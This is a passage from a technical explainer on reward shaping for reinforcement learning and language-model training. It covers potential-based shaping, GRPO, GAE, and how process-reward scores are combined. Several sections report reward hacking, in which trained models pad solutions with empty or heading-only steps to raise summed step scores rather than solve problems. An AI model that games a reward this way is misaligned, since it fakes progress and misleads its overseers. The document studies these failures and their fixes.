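A potential of 2, the average reward under the current policy, removes all the noise, while a potential of 8 makes it much worse. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (2023) shows that in one-step episodes, a positive potential more than twice as large as every available reward increases the variance. It adds that this can easily happen when the potential is the optimal value function, V\*, and the policy is still poor. So although V\* is a good target for the potential in Q-learning, a policy gradient needs the value of the current policy.

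Shaping also can't guide a policy-gradient learner to a goal it never reaches. If every attempt fails, the shaped returns are −Φ(sₜ), so the updates change the policy at random but still average zero. A Q-learner in the same position moves towards high potential because its error uses the estimate for the next state, which does not yet include the later losses of potential that the full return includes.

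According to Canonaco and colleagues, shaping has one practical advantage over an ordinary baseline. The potential need not come from the agent's own data, so a designer can compute it from a simplified version of the task before training starts.

### One score per answer: shaping cancels

GRPO, which compares several answers to the same prompt, removes even the effect on noise. In its usual form, the program gives each answer a total reward R and computes

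A = (R − group mean) / (group standard deviation),

with a tiny constant in the denominator to avoid division by zero. Every token of the answer then gets the same weight A. As *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out, the rewards can therefore affect the update only through one number per answer.

Correct shaping subtracts Φ(s₀) from each total, and all the answers start from the same prompt, so every total falls by the same amount. Suppose four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 1, and the prompt has a potential of 0.3. The shaped totals are 0.7, −0.3, −0.3 and 0.7. The mean falls from 0.5 to 0.2, but each answer is still 0.5 above or below it. The update is therefore the same as without shaping, however much computation went into the intermediate potentials. If all four answers fail, every total is −0.3 and the update is zero, as it was without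 shaping.

Shaping can affect this comparison only if the terminal potential differs between answers. *PhysEDA* (2026), a paper on automated chip design, makes this point about placing components on an empty layout. The starting potential is the same for every attempt, so the baseline cancels it, and the remaining shaping term depends only on the finished layout. As the previous section showed, such a term can change which policy is best.

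The rewards also cancel only if the program adds them up before comparing them. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained language-model agents with a version of GRPO that compares single steps instead. In ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, the agent predicted what it would observe next and earned 0.1 times the change in its prediction score. Because these rewards telescope, they could add at most 0.1 to an episode's total, compared with 10 for completing the task.

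The program pooled the steps of four attempts, up to 200 steps, and divided each step's reward by the spread of the pooled rewards. When all four attempts failed, the rewards varied only because of the prediction rewards and a small penalty for invalid actions, so the division scaled these small differences up to the usual size. Shrinking the prediction reward didn't help because the spread shrank with it. Agents trained with prediction-reward coefficients of 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01 all ended with success rates of 1 per cent or less. On ALFWorld, the collapsed agents made almost perfect predictions but almost never completed a task. Removing only the division restored the success rate to that of training without the prediction reward.

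Wang's prediction score depends on the policy, so the shaping theorem would not have applied to it in any case. But the division would amplify the differences of a fixed potential in the same way.

### Learners with a critic: cutting off the sum

Many policy-gradient programs train a second model, the critic, to estimate the value V of each state under the current policy. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, showed how such programs can get more from shaping than a baseline. They use the critic as the potential, so the shaped reward at step t is

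δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ).

If the critic is exact, δₜ shows on average how much better the action was than the policy's usual choice in that state. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) adds up these shaped rewards with an extra discount λ between 0 and 1:

Aₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

At λ = 1, the sum telescopes to Gₜ − V(sₜ), the full return minus a baseline. At λ = 0, only δₜ remains, so the learner uses the critic's prediction in place of everything that happens later.

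Suppose a task has four steps, a reward of 1 at the end and no discount (γ = 1). The critic's value for the start is 0.5, and only the second step noticeably improves the agent's prospects.

| Step | Value before and after | Credit at λ = 1 | Credit at λ = 0.5 | Credit at λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 → 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.21 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 → 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.9 → 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 |
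| 4 | 0.9 → end, reward 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With λ = 1, the useless first step gets as much credit as the decisive second one, and it would take many more samples to tell them apart, whereas with λ = 0 a single episode is enough to do so.

Lowering λ introduces bias when the critic is wrong. If the critic mistakenly assigns 0.2 to the state after step 2, the credit for that step at λ = 0 is −0.3, and training discourages the step that made success likely. At λ = 1, step 2 still gets 0.5. Step 3 gets 0.8 instead of 0.1, but this error is in the baseline, so it averages out over many attempts. At λ = 0.5, step 2 gets 0.075, which is positive but small.

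GAE deliberately uses the kind of mismatch described earlier, discounting by γ in the shaping reward and by γλ in the sum. This does no harm with an exact critic, because every δ after the present action is zero on average under the current policy, so discounting those terms removes only noise. With an arbitrary potential, the mismatch would favour some policies over others. By the 1/(1 − γ) rule of thumb, using γλ in place of γ shortens the horizon from 100 steps to about 17 when γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95.

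Schulman and colleagues found that values of λ slightly below 1 worked best. On a pole-balancing task, averaged over 21 runs, the best values were between 0.92 and 0.99 for λ and between 0.96 and 0.99 for γ. For a simulated two-legged robot learning to walk, averaged over nine runs, the best λ was between 0.96 and 0.99. They found that λ = 0 led to excessive bias and poor performance.

A designer who adds a separate potential Φ to such a program should expect only a temporary effect. Once the critic has learned the values of the shaped task, V − Φ, the shaped δ is

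r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] − [V(s) − Φ(s)] = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

which no longer contains Φ. The potential therefore helps or hinders only while the critic is still learning, much as it does in Q-learning.

GRPO has no critic, but a program can estimate values by sampling. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, cut each mathematics solution into six segments, had the model finish it four times from each cut, and added the change in the success rate over a segment to the usual weight of its tokens. Each segment gets only its own change, as at λ = 0, so the changes do not telescope. After equal numbers of updates, a small Qwen2.5 model trained this way was 1.5 percentage points more accurate than with ordinary GRPO. But the extra continuations took up 91 per cent of all generated tokens. For the same number of tokens, ordinary GRPO made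 584 updates instead of 50 and was 14.3 points more accurate. At equal training time, it was 7.8 points more accurate.

### Measurements on robots and games

Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, tested shaping on a simulated humanoid robot learning to run at a commanded speed. They compared the task's own rewards with two versions that added guidance to stay upright, keep the body at a height of 0.6 metres and move the legs symmetrically. One version rewarded these qualities directly at every step, and the other used them as potentials. Each version had ten training runs, with 4,096 simulated robots per run.

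The potential-based version learned only slightly faster and reached a slightly higher score on the task's own rewards. This fits the argument above, since the program used a critic with λ = 0.95. The variance in final scores between runs was also lower, at 0.95, compared with 1.91 for direct rewards and 2.03 without guidance.

The main advantage of using potentials was that the weights needed less tuning. Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of each guidance term from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. Performance changed little with potentials, but large direct rewards led the robot to satisfy the guidance terms at the expense of the task. Directly rewarding an upright torso was especially harmful, because a running body has to lean and sway. Even at the tuned weights, direct rewards kept the robot's average height at 0.596 metres, almost exactly the target, while the robot trained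 with potentials averaged 0.639 metres.

Their shaping was not quite policy-invariant. The return used γ = 0.99, but they shaped with plain differences in potential because they found training unstable with the correct discount. This is the same as correct shaping plus a direct reward one hundredth the size of the potential, which is probably too small to explain the results.

Shaping has sped up learning more in tasks where rewards are rare. Canonaco and colleagues trained deep Q-networks, which replace Q-learning's table with a neural network, on three Atari games. Like Cipollone and colleagues, they took the potential from a simplified version of each task. For Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a busy road, they used an empty road with 177 states. For Q\*Bert, in which the player colours tiles, they left out the enemies. For Venture, a treasure hunt, they modelled only the search for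 the doors of the rooms.

Over ten runs per game, shaping sped up learning in Freeway and helped much more in Q\*Bert and Venture. It helped most in Venture, where an agent must carry out a long plan before it earns any points. In Q\*Bert, the shaped network matched a standard image-based network with about a quarter of the experience. That comparison overstates the benefit of shaping, because the shaped network took the game's memory as input, which lists positions directly. Shaping also beat an unshaped network with the same input in all three games, which is a fairer comparison.

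### Potentials from pretrained models

Writing a simplified game takes work, so some researchers now get the potential from a model that already has general knowledge. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, showed a small vision-language model pairs of images from a robot task and asked which image was closer to the goal. They trained a network on the answers and used its output as the potential. In line with their earlier limit on scale, they capped the potential at 0.9 for a goal reward of 1 and set it to zero in terminal states.

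A robot arm trained with shaping learned faster than one trained with only the goal reward on seven tasks, such as pressing a button or opening a microwave, with five runs each. The advantage was slight for opening a drawer and opening a door, where the model's answers were no better than guessing. On the button task, the answers were right only 59 per cent of the time, yet shaping beat a hand-designed reward. When the researchers added the learned score directly to the reward instead of using it as a potential, the arm learned worse policies on three of the five main tasks.

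To test the role of accuracy, they replaced the model on the door task with a program that gave wrong answers at a chosen rate, and ran each setting 20 times. Learning was clearly faster when at least 60 per cent of the answers were right. When most were wrong, the arm learned more slowly at first than it did without shaping, but it eventually did better, even when every answer was wrong. Some of the benefit may therefore come from making the arm explore more, regardless of whether the potential is right about the goal.

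In *World Potential Model*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to language-model agents in ALFWorld and in ScienceWorld, a text game about science experiments. For each task, they made a list of milestones from one successful attempt. They used a frozen Qwen3-VL-32B model to judge which milestone the agent had reached, and set the potential from that milestone's position on the list. As in GAE, they summed the shaped rewards with an extra discount, here called ρ. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over three runs.

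| Agent | ALFWorld, GRPO | ALFWorld, with potentials | ScienceWorld, GRPO | ScienceWorld, with potentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.9 | 60.5 | 51.6 | 55.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.7 | 72.1 | 66.4 | 74.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 48.4 | 53.6 | 43.0 | 46.1 |

The agents improved in all six comparisons, by about five points on average. But Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this shaping does not preserve the best policy. Their potential measures progress already made, whereas a critic predicts future reward. Later changes in their potential don't average to zero, so the extra discount gives the agent a lasting incentive to reach milestones early, even if a slower route would succeed more often.

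## Why adding up prefix scores counts early text many times

In potential-based shaping, the reward for each step is the change in a potential. A designer with a model that scores partial solutions may use the score itself as the reward at each step, instead of the change in score. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) starts from an objective of this kind. It adds up the scores of all the prefixes of a solution, multiplies the sum by a weight, and adds a separate reward if the final answer is correct.

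A prefix score measures how good everything written so far is, much as a bank balance reflects every deposit to date. An increment measures what one step added, like a single deposit. The deposits add up to the final balance, but adding up the balances from the end of each day gives a much larger number, because it counts the first deposit once for every day.

### The repetition formula

Let step i add qᵢ to the quality of a text, and let the prefix score after t steps be Sₜ = q₁ + … + qₜ. For a text of four steps, the prefix scores are

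S₁ = q₁

S₂ = q₁ + q₂

S₃ = q₁ + q₂ + q₃

S₄ = q₁ + q₂ + q₃ + q₄.

Their sum contains q₁ four times, q₂ three times, q₃ twice and q₄ once. In a text of T steps, qᵢ appears in Sᵢ and in every later prefix score, which makes T − i + 1 appearances, so

S₁ + S₂ + … + S_T = Σ (T − i + 1)·qᵢ, with i running from 1 to T.

If four steps each add 1 to the score, the full text scores 4, but its prefix scores are 1, 2, 3 and 4, which sum to 10. For T such steps the sum is T(T + 1)/2, so a thousand steps give 500,500. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the sum.

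The formula applies to any sequence of prefix scores, because we can define qₜ as Sₜ − Sₜ₋₁, with S₀ = 0. The sum can rank two texts of the same length wrongly. Suppose the steps of one text add 2, 0, 0 and 0 to its score, and those of another add 0, 0, 0 and 5. The finished texts are worth 2 and 5, but their prefix scores sum to 8 and 5. Training on the sum would favour the worse text because its score rises earlier.

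Rewarding each step with the difference between neighbouring scores, Sₜ − Sₜ₋₁, counts each qₜ only once. These rewards add up to S_T, so four steps worth 1 each give 4. The total still depends on the score of the finished text, which can change the best policy unless the designer wants to reward that score or the last step subtracts it.

Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues (2016), in *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction*, used such differences to train a model on German–English translation. They wanted a high BLEU score, which measures how closely a translation matches a human reference. One score at the end of each sentence gave the critic very little to learn from, so they scored every prefix and rewarded each word by the change in score. If the prefixes of a four-word translation scored 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6, the rewards would be 0.1, 0.2, 0 and 0.3. These add up to 0.6, the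 score of the whole translation, whereas the prefix scores add up to 1.3. Because the total reward equals the BLEU score of the whole translation, the best policy stays the same.

### Credit for what was already there

With levels as rewards, a policy-gradient update also credits steps for quality that earlier text created. Counting only the rewards that follow a step doesn't prevent this, because every later level contains the earlier quality. The return-to-go from step t is

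(T − t + 1)·Sₜ₋₁ + Σ (T − i + 1)·qᵢ, with i running from t to T.

The first part is the quality that existed before step t, counted once for every step still to come. Suppose the first step of a solution contains the key idea and adds 0.8, and the next three steps add nothing.

| Step | Added quality | Prefix score | Return-to-go with prefix scores as rewards | Return-to-go with differences as rewards |
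|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

A baseline that depends only on the state cannot remove the inherited part when texts vary in length. Each further step adds the inherited score again, so the size of the inherited part depends on how many more steps the model takes before stopping. If every text had the same length, the inherited part would depend only on the state, and a baseline could subtract it.

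Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *ViStep-RL*, compared the two kinds of reward on agents that answer questions by inspecting images with software tools. Each task consists of linked subgoals, and a checking program tracks which ones the agent has established with valid evidence. The level is the weighted share of subgoals established so far. Suppose the agent takes T actions, and at step t it establishes a subgoal of weight w, out of a total weight of W, and keeps it. If the reward after every action is the level, that subgoal adds w(T − t + 1)/W to the total reward. If the reward is the change in level, the subgoal adds only w/W. In a task with ten equal subgoals and 30 actions, a subgoal established at the fifth action would add 2.6 with the first reward and 0.1 with the second.

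Training on differences raised the share of the 500 test episodes in which agents completed every subgoal, including the final answer, by 3.2 percentage points. Two features of the set-up may have kept the gain small. A fixed budget limits the number of actions, so an agent can't prolong an episode to collect more reward. The training program also compares each action's reward only with the rewards of other actions at a similar level of progress, which cancels much of the inherited score.

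Hand-written bonuses can repeat in the same way. An agent could earn 0.2 once for picking up a key, or 0.2 at every step while it holds the key. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* warns that repeating bonuses can favour longer episodes or delayed endings. A one-time bonus doesn't accumulate, but it can still change which behaviour is best.

### Discounting limits the repetition

If the return discounts later rewards, each repetition of qᵢ counts a little less than the one before. Compared with counting qᵢ once, at step i, the prefix scores count it

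1 + γ + γ² + … + γᵀ⁻ⁱ = (1 − γᵀ⁻ⁱ⁺¹)/(1 − γ)

times. This number can't exceed the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), or 100 when γ = 0.99. In a text of 1,000 steps, the first step then counts almost exactly 100 times, step 501 about 99 times, step 901 about 63 times and the last step once.

Discounting therefore removes most of the difference between early and middle steps, but still counts nearly all of them dozens of times. An agent that reaches a level of 0.9 and then does nothing useful can collect a total reward of up to 90. At γ = 1, the usual setting for language models, only the length limit caps this total.

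### A bounded score has an unbounded sum

Many process reward models score each step with a number between 0 and 1, such as the estimated chance that the solution will end correctly. The sum of these scores can still grow with the number of steps. If the chance of success stays at 0.8, ten steps earn a total of 8 and fifty steps earn 40, although the longer solution is no more likely to be correct.

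A solution that stalls can therefore earn more than one that succeeds. Suppose the chance of success is 0.4 after the prompt. One solution raises it to 0.5, 0.7 and finally 1 in three steps, so its scores sum to 2.2. Another raises it to 0.5 in the first step and stays there through the fifth, so its scores sum to 2.5. If each step is rewarded by the change in score instead, the successful solution earns 0.6 and the stalled one 0.1.

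A prefix score that estimates the chance of success is never negative, so another step can never lower the sum. A mistake reduces the total reward because it lowers every later score, but the model still earns more by continuing after it than by stopping. If the chance of success falls to 0.05 and stays there, each further step still adds 0.05.

Adding up levels is correct when the designer cares about the level at every moment, as in Cart Pole, where keeping the pole up for longer is better. In a written solution, the finished answer is usually what matters, and how long the solution looked promising along the way does not.

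### When filler outweighs a correct answer

Filler steps add more reward than a correct answer once their number exceeds the weight of correctness divided by the weighted score of one step. Gao and colleagues gave a correct answer a weight of 5 and the step scores a weight of 1. If a filler step that restates the question scores 0.9, six such steps add 5.4, so a wrong answer with them earns more than an otherwise equal correct answer without them.

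| Score of each filler step | Steps needed at weight 5 | Steps needed at weight 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6 | 56 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 101 |
| 0.2 | 26 | 251 |

A larger weight on correctness only raises the number of filler steps needed to outweigh it. If a solution can have 200 steps and each can score up to 1, the weight would have to be above 200 to rule out the problem. A real improvement in one step's score would then hardly affect the total.

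Correct answers can also contain filler, so a correct answer padded to the length limit gets the highest total. But during training, the model can raise its reward either by solving more problems or by writing more steps. With a weight of 5 on correctness, raising the chance of a correct answer from 60 to 70 per cent adds 0.5 on average, while a single filler step adds 0.9. Filler is also much easier to learn, and models trained on summed prefix scores did learn to add it.

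When the reward is the difference between successive prefix scores, filler that leaves the score at 0.9 earns nothing. Filler that raises the score slightly earns something, but a score between 0 and 1 can't rise by more than 1 in total, however many steps the model writes. At weight 5, that gain is too small to outweigh a correct answer.

### What averaging fixes

Dividing the sum by the number of steps stops it from growing with length. A solution whose prefixes all score 0.8 then earns 0.8 whether it has ten steps or fifty. Early quality still matters more than late quality, however, because the average gives the first step's contribution a weight of 1 and the last step's a weight of 1/T, where T is the number of steps.

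Filler also raises the average whenever it scores above the current average. If four steps have prefix scores of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, their average is 0.675. Repeating the conclusion four more times, at 0.9 each time, raises the average to 0.79.

Gao and colleagues tested this by padding a reference solution with nonsense steps such as "Step done" at the end, repeats of a middle step, or repeats of the last sentence, which stated the answer. The plain sum gave much higher returns to solutions with nonsense steps or a repeated middle step. Averaging failed only when the last sentence was repeated, and enough repeats gave the padded solution a higher return than the reference. They also tried subtracting a penalty for each step, which favoured the padded solution in all three tests. With a penalty of 0.5 per step, a filler step that scores 0.9 would still add 0.4 to the return. A penalty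 large enough to stop such filler would also make most useful steps lower the return.

Averaging the scores of separate steps also dilutes errors. A proof with nine valid steps and one fatal error averages 0.9, and adding thirty valid but useless steps raises the average to 0.975. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for mathematical reasoning, found that this dilution narrowed the gaps between language models ranked by average PRM score. The lowest-ranked model scored about 77 per cent of the top model's score. On a stricter measure, which penalises a solution for its first error, the lowest score was about 48 per cent of the highest.

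### The right combination depends on what the score means

A score of 0.9 for a step can mean different things in different reward models, so the values alone don't determine how to combine the scores.

| What the score measures | Valid combination |
|---|---|
| Chance that the solution will end correctly | The last score, or the sum of the changes |
| Chance that every step so far is right | The last score, or the sum of the changes |
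| Chance that this step is right, given that the earlier ones are | The product, or the sum of the logarithms |
| A separate contribution by this step | The sum |

The product follows from the chain rule of probability:

P(all steps right) = P(step 1 right) × P(step 2 right, given step 1 right) × …

If the four steps of a solution have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9 of being right, each given that the earlier steps are right, the whole solution is right with probability 0.45, the product of the four. Jang explains that the probability that a language model will write a particular text is likewise the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

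Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum without changing the ranking of solutions. *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation* (2024) does this for numerical stability, since a product of many numbers below 1 can become too small for a computer to represent. Adding steps can't raise a sum of logarithms the way it raises a sum of scores, because the logarithm of a probability is at most zero. A filler step at 0.9 lowers the total by about 0.105 instead of raising it by 0.9.

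Adding the probabilities themselves gives the expected number of right steps, not the chance that every step is right. If twenty independent steps are each right with probability 0.9, the expected number is 18, but the chance that all twenty are right is only 12 per cent. A model can raise the sum without limit by writing more easy steps.

The wording of a definition can decide which rule applies. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) defines a step's score as the probability that the step contains no error, given the question and the solution so far, and multiplies these scores. This is close to what the chain rule needs, although the solution's text doesn't settle whether the earlier steps were right. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, describe a PRM as estimating whether the steps so far are correct. On that definition, the scores in the four-step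 example would be 0.9, 0.72, 0.504 and 0.4536, and the last one is already the answer. Multiplying them gives 0.148, because

0.9 × 0.72 × 0.504 × 0.4536 = 0.9⁴ × 0.8³ × 0.7² × 0.9.

The same repetition formula applies here, with powers in place of multiples. The repetition makes long solutions look worse than they are, whereas in a sum of scores it makes them look better.

Adding up scores is right when they measure separate contributions, such as points for different exam questions, as long as the model can't earn the same contribution twice. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) enforces this by rewarding a step only if it raises the model's confidence in the correct answer above every earlier level. Rewarding every rise without penalizing falls would repeat the mistake in the bicycle example, because the model would earn 0.2 each time its confidence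 rose from 0.3 to 0.5. Under the paper's rule, returning to 0.5 earns nothing. The total reward is the highest confidence reached minus the starting level, so a solution loses no credit if confidence peaks at 0.9 and then falls to 0.2.

### Choosing among finished answers

Developers also need to combine step scores when they use a PRM to choose among finished answers. In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N answers to the same question, and a program picks the one with the highest combined score. A poor rule for combining scores does less harm here than in training, because it can only make the program pick a worse answer from a fixed list, while training changes what the model writes.

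Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, argue that the rule for combining step scores should depend on what the scores mean. Many PRMs learn from success estimates, which the training program gets by completing the solution several times from each step. Zhang and colleagues point out that multiplying these estimates makes no sense because estimates for successive steps depend on one another, and that the last estimate already takes the whole solution into account. If the PRM instead learned to judge whether each step is correct, they recommend using the product or the minimum of the scores.

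They compared the three rules on seven benchmarks, choosing among eight answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. The table gives the average accuracy for five of the PRMs.

| PRM | Source of step labels | Last | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd | Success estimates | 65.4% | 64.3% | 64.9% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Success estimates | 64.1% | 64.2% | 64.5% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | Success estimates | 63.1% | 64.9% | 63.5% |
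| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Human annotators | 64.7% | 64.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Success estimates that a judge model confirmed | 66.1% | 67.6% | 67.1% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the last score works significantly better for PRMs trained on success estimates. Their evidence is weaker than this suggests, because the last score ranks third for two of the three such models in the table. One reason may be that training often turns the estimate into a yes-or-no label. In their version, a step counts as correct if any of eight completions reaches the right answer, so the label measures neither the chance of success nor whether the step itself is correct.

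Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, give clearer support. They trained their verifier directly on the estimated chances, without converting them to yes-or-no labels, and found that using the last score worked better than using the minimum or the product. Earlier work had found the minimum best, and they attribute the different result to this difference in labels.

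In other comparisons, the rule hardly matters. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), whose PRM learned from human labels, found only minor differences between the product and the minimum. It chose the product, but noted that the product is slightly biased against solutions with more steps. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) compared the last score with the product on answers from four language models, and the averages differed by at most one percentage point. Zhang and colleagues also found that, for four of the PRMs they examined, the lowest step score was on the final step in more than 40 per cent of answers. The minimum and the last score are the same number in those answers, which makes near-ties less surprising.

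*The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) also tried the mean and the maximum. The maximum did poorly, as one would expect, since one excellent step can't make up for an error elsewhere. The mean did slightly better than the minimum, but the paper kept the minimum because a single error invalidates a proof. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) follows the now-common practice of using the product for PRMs that classify steps as right or wrong and the minimum for those that return other real-valued scores.

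For PRMs that judge images as well as text, *Grounding the Score* (2026) compared five rules and found the geometric mean best or nearly best throughout. The geometric mean is the T-th root of the product of the T step scores, so it doesn't shrink just because a solution has more steps. Another rule, the streak score, adds the length of the current run of correct steps at each correct step and subtracts 1 at each wrong one. Four correct steps in a row therefore give 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10, just as adding up prefix scores does. The paper rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1, which removes the reward for length, but the score still depends strangely on where an error falls. In a nine-step solution, a single wrong step lowers the raw score from 45 to 35 if it comes last, but to 19 if it comes in the middle.

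The product can also reward a solution for omitting a step. Zheng (2026) illustrates this in *StrictPRMBench* with step scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9. Deleting the step at 0.7 raises the product from 0.454 to 0.648, a gain of 43 per cent, even if the argument needed that step. The geometric mean rises by only 5 per cent. If the other scores stay the same, deleting any step that scores below 1 raises the product, but the geometric mean rises only if the deleted step scored below that mean.

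In practice the PRM rescores the shortened solution and may give it lower scores because a step is missing. To measure the net effect, Zheng deleted a step from one solution in each set of 32 and replaced another candidate in the set with the edited version. Averaged over seven scoring models and two benchmarks, the edit changed the selected solution 9.6 percentage points more often with the product than with the geometric mean. For the Qwen scoring model the differences were much smaller and not clearly distinguishable from chance.

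The product and the geometric mean were almost equally accurate on the unedited sets. With the Qwen model, each rule picked a correct answer to 447 of 500 GSM8K questions, and on 500 MATH questions the product picked 372 correct answers and the geometric mean 369. But the two rules picked different solutions to 121 of the GSM8K questions and 216 of the MATH questions. A benchmark that checks only final answers can therefore miss large differences in which reasoning a rule selects.

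### Scores over rounds of revision

When a model revises a complete piece of work several times, each version gets its own score, and the designer has to decide how much credit an early version deserves for a later success. This choice arose in *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025), which trained a model to write GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. After each turn, the training program tests the kernel, and the model sees the result before it tries again. An incorrect kernel scores 0. A correct one scores 0.3 plus its speed relative to a standard implementation, so a correct kernel that matches the standard speed scores 1.3.

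They first tried scoring each turn only by its own kernel, which failed to reward weak early versions that led to fast kernels later. They also tried giving every turn the best score in the attempt, which did not reflect what each turn had contributed. They then compared two compromises, the discounted sum and the discounted maximum of the current and later scores, each with γ = 0.4 and γ = 0.8.

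Two invented attempts show how the rules differ. Both begin with an incorrect kernel. In the cautious attempt, the next three kernels are correct and run at ordinary speed. In the ambitious attempt, the next two kernels also fail, and the last is three times as fast as the standard. The table gives the credit for the first turn.

| Rule | Cautious attempt (0, 1.3, 1.3, 1.3) | Ambitious attempt (0, 0, 0, 3.3) |
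|---|---|---|
| Own score only | 0 | 0 |
| Best score in the attempt | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| Sum, γ = 0.4 | 0.81 | 0.21 |
| Sum, γ = 0.8 | 2.54 | 1.69 |
| Maximum, γ = 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Maximum, γ = 0.8 | 1.04 | 1.69 |

At γ = 0.8, the cautious attempt scores higher under the sum because the sum counts the same kernel three times. The maximum counts that kernel only once, so the ambitious attempt scores higher. Baronio and colleagues describe the trade-off similarly, saying that the sum encourages several good kernels and the maximum encourages a single very fast one.

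In their experiments, the sum with γ = 0.4 improved most over eight turns, although its first kernels were slower and less often correct. The maximum with γ = 0.8 did better when the model had fewer turns. They used the sum with γ = 0.4 for the final model and noted that limited computing power had kept them from comparing more exhaustively.

This success doesn't carry over to summing prefix scores of a long text, because the number of turns was fixed and the model couldn't earn more by adding turns. Also, at γ = 0.4, even an endlessly repeated kernel counts at most 1.67 times. None of the rules they compared rewards improvement alone. Such a rule could credit each turn with the best score of the whole attempt minus the best score before that turn. The first turn would then get 1.3 in the cautious attempt and 3.3 in the ambitious one, and the two turns that only resubmitted a working kernel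 would get nothing.

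## Language models trained on summed step scores

In 2024, Gao and colleagues trained a language model on the objective described above, a reward for a correct answer plus the sum of the PRM's scores for every prefix. Training made the model worse at mathematics. Researchers have since tried other ways of turning step scores into rewards, but in many of these attempts, models learned to change the number of steps they wrote instead of solving more problems.

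### Empty steps worth 146 points

Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small and weak model by present standards. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that has a critic and limits how far a single update can move the model. They trained their process reward model (PRM) on automatic labels, which marked a step as correct if any of eight attempts to finish the solution from that step reached the right answer.

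The table shows accuracy on the MATH test set. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token, while sampling draws each token at random according to its probability.

| Reward | Epochs of training | Greedy | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 0 | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| Correctness only | 5 | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| Correctness + outcome model's score | 5 | 30.6% | 27.1% |
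| Correctness + summed PRM scores | 1 | 11.2% | 14.7% |
| Correctness + standardised PRM scores | 2 | 29.7% | 27.1% |
| Correctness + standardised PRM scores | 5 | 12.4% | 12.8% |
| Correctness + Clip | 5 | 30.3% | 28.4% |
| Correctness + Delta | 5 | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| Correctness + Clip and Delta | 5 | 31.4% | 28.2% |

Training on the summed scores cut greedy accuracy to less than half its starting value in one epoch (one pass through the training questions). Accuracy fell further after that, so the table gives the early figure.

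The trained model's solution to one problem, finding the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35, shows what went wrong. The first five steps read like headings, such as "Understand pattern" and "Establish formula", and score between 0.93 and 0.98. The last steps contain little more than a word such as "ready" or "nothing", and score between 0.12 and 0.20. The total return is 146.42. Since a step can earn at most 1 and a correct answer earns 5, the solution must have more than 140 steps.

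The PRM gave the empty steps low scores, but at 0.15 each, 34 of them still add up to more than the reward for a correct answer. The headings are a separate problem, because the PRM gave almost full marks to steps that introduce a calculation without doing it.

The outcome model, which estimates whether the finished answer is correct, neither helped nor hurt. Gao and colleagues suggest that it adds nothing when the program can already check the answer. Standardising the PRM scores, as earlier work had done, only delayed the failure until the third epoch. A likely reason is that steps with above-average scores still earn a positive reward, so the language model can gain by writing more of them.

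### Clip and Delta

A fixed charge per step and division by the number of steps had both failed on padded solutions, as the previous section described. Gao and colleagues therefore proposed two other ways to limit the total. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold η from each score and replaces any positive result with zero:

reward = min(score − η, 0).

If η is 0.5, for example, a filler step that scores 0.9 adds nothing to the total, and one that scores 0.15 lowers it by 0.35. Filler can therefore never raise the total. Returns for the padded solutions under Clip fell as the padding grew.

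Clip gives no credit for progress. The highest possible total is zero, and a solution with one acceptable step receives the same total as a solution with twenty. Each further step can lower the total but never raise it, so Clip slightly favours short solutions. Only the correctness reward trains the model to write the steps it needs.

The second repair, Delta, uses differences between neighbouring scores. For a solution with four steps and prefix scores S₁ to S₄, the rewards are

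S₁ − S₂, S₂ − S₃, S₃ and 0.

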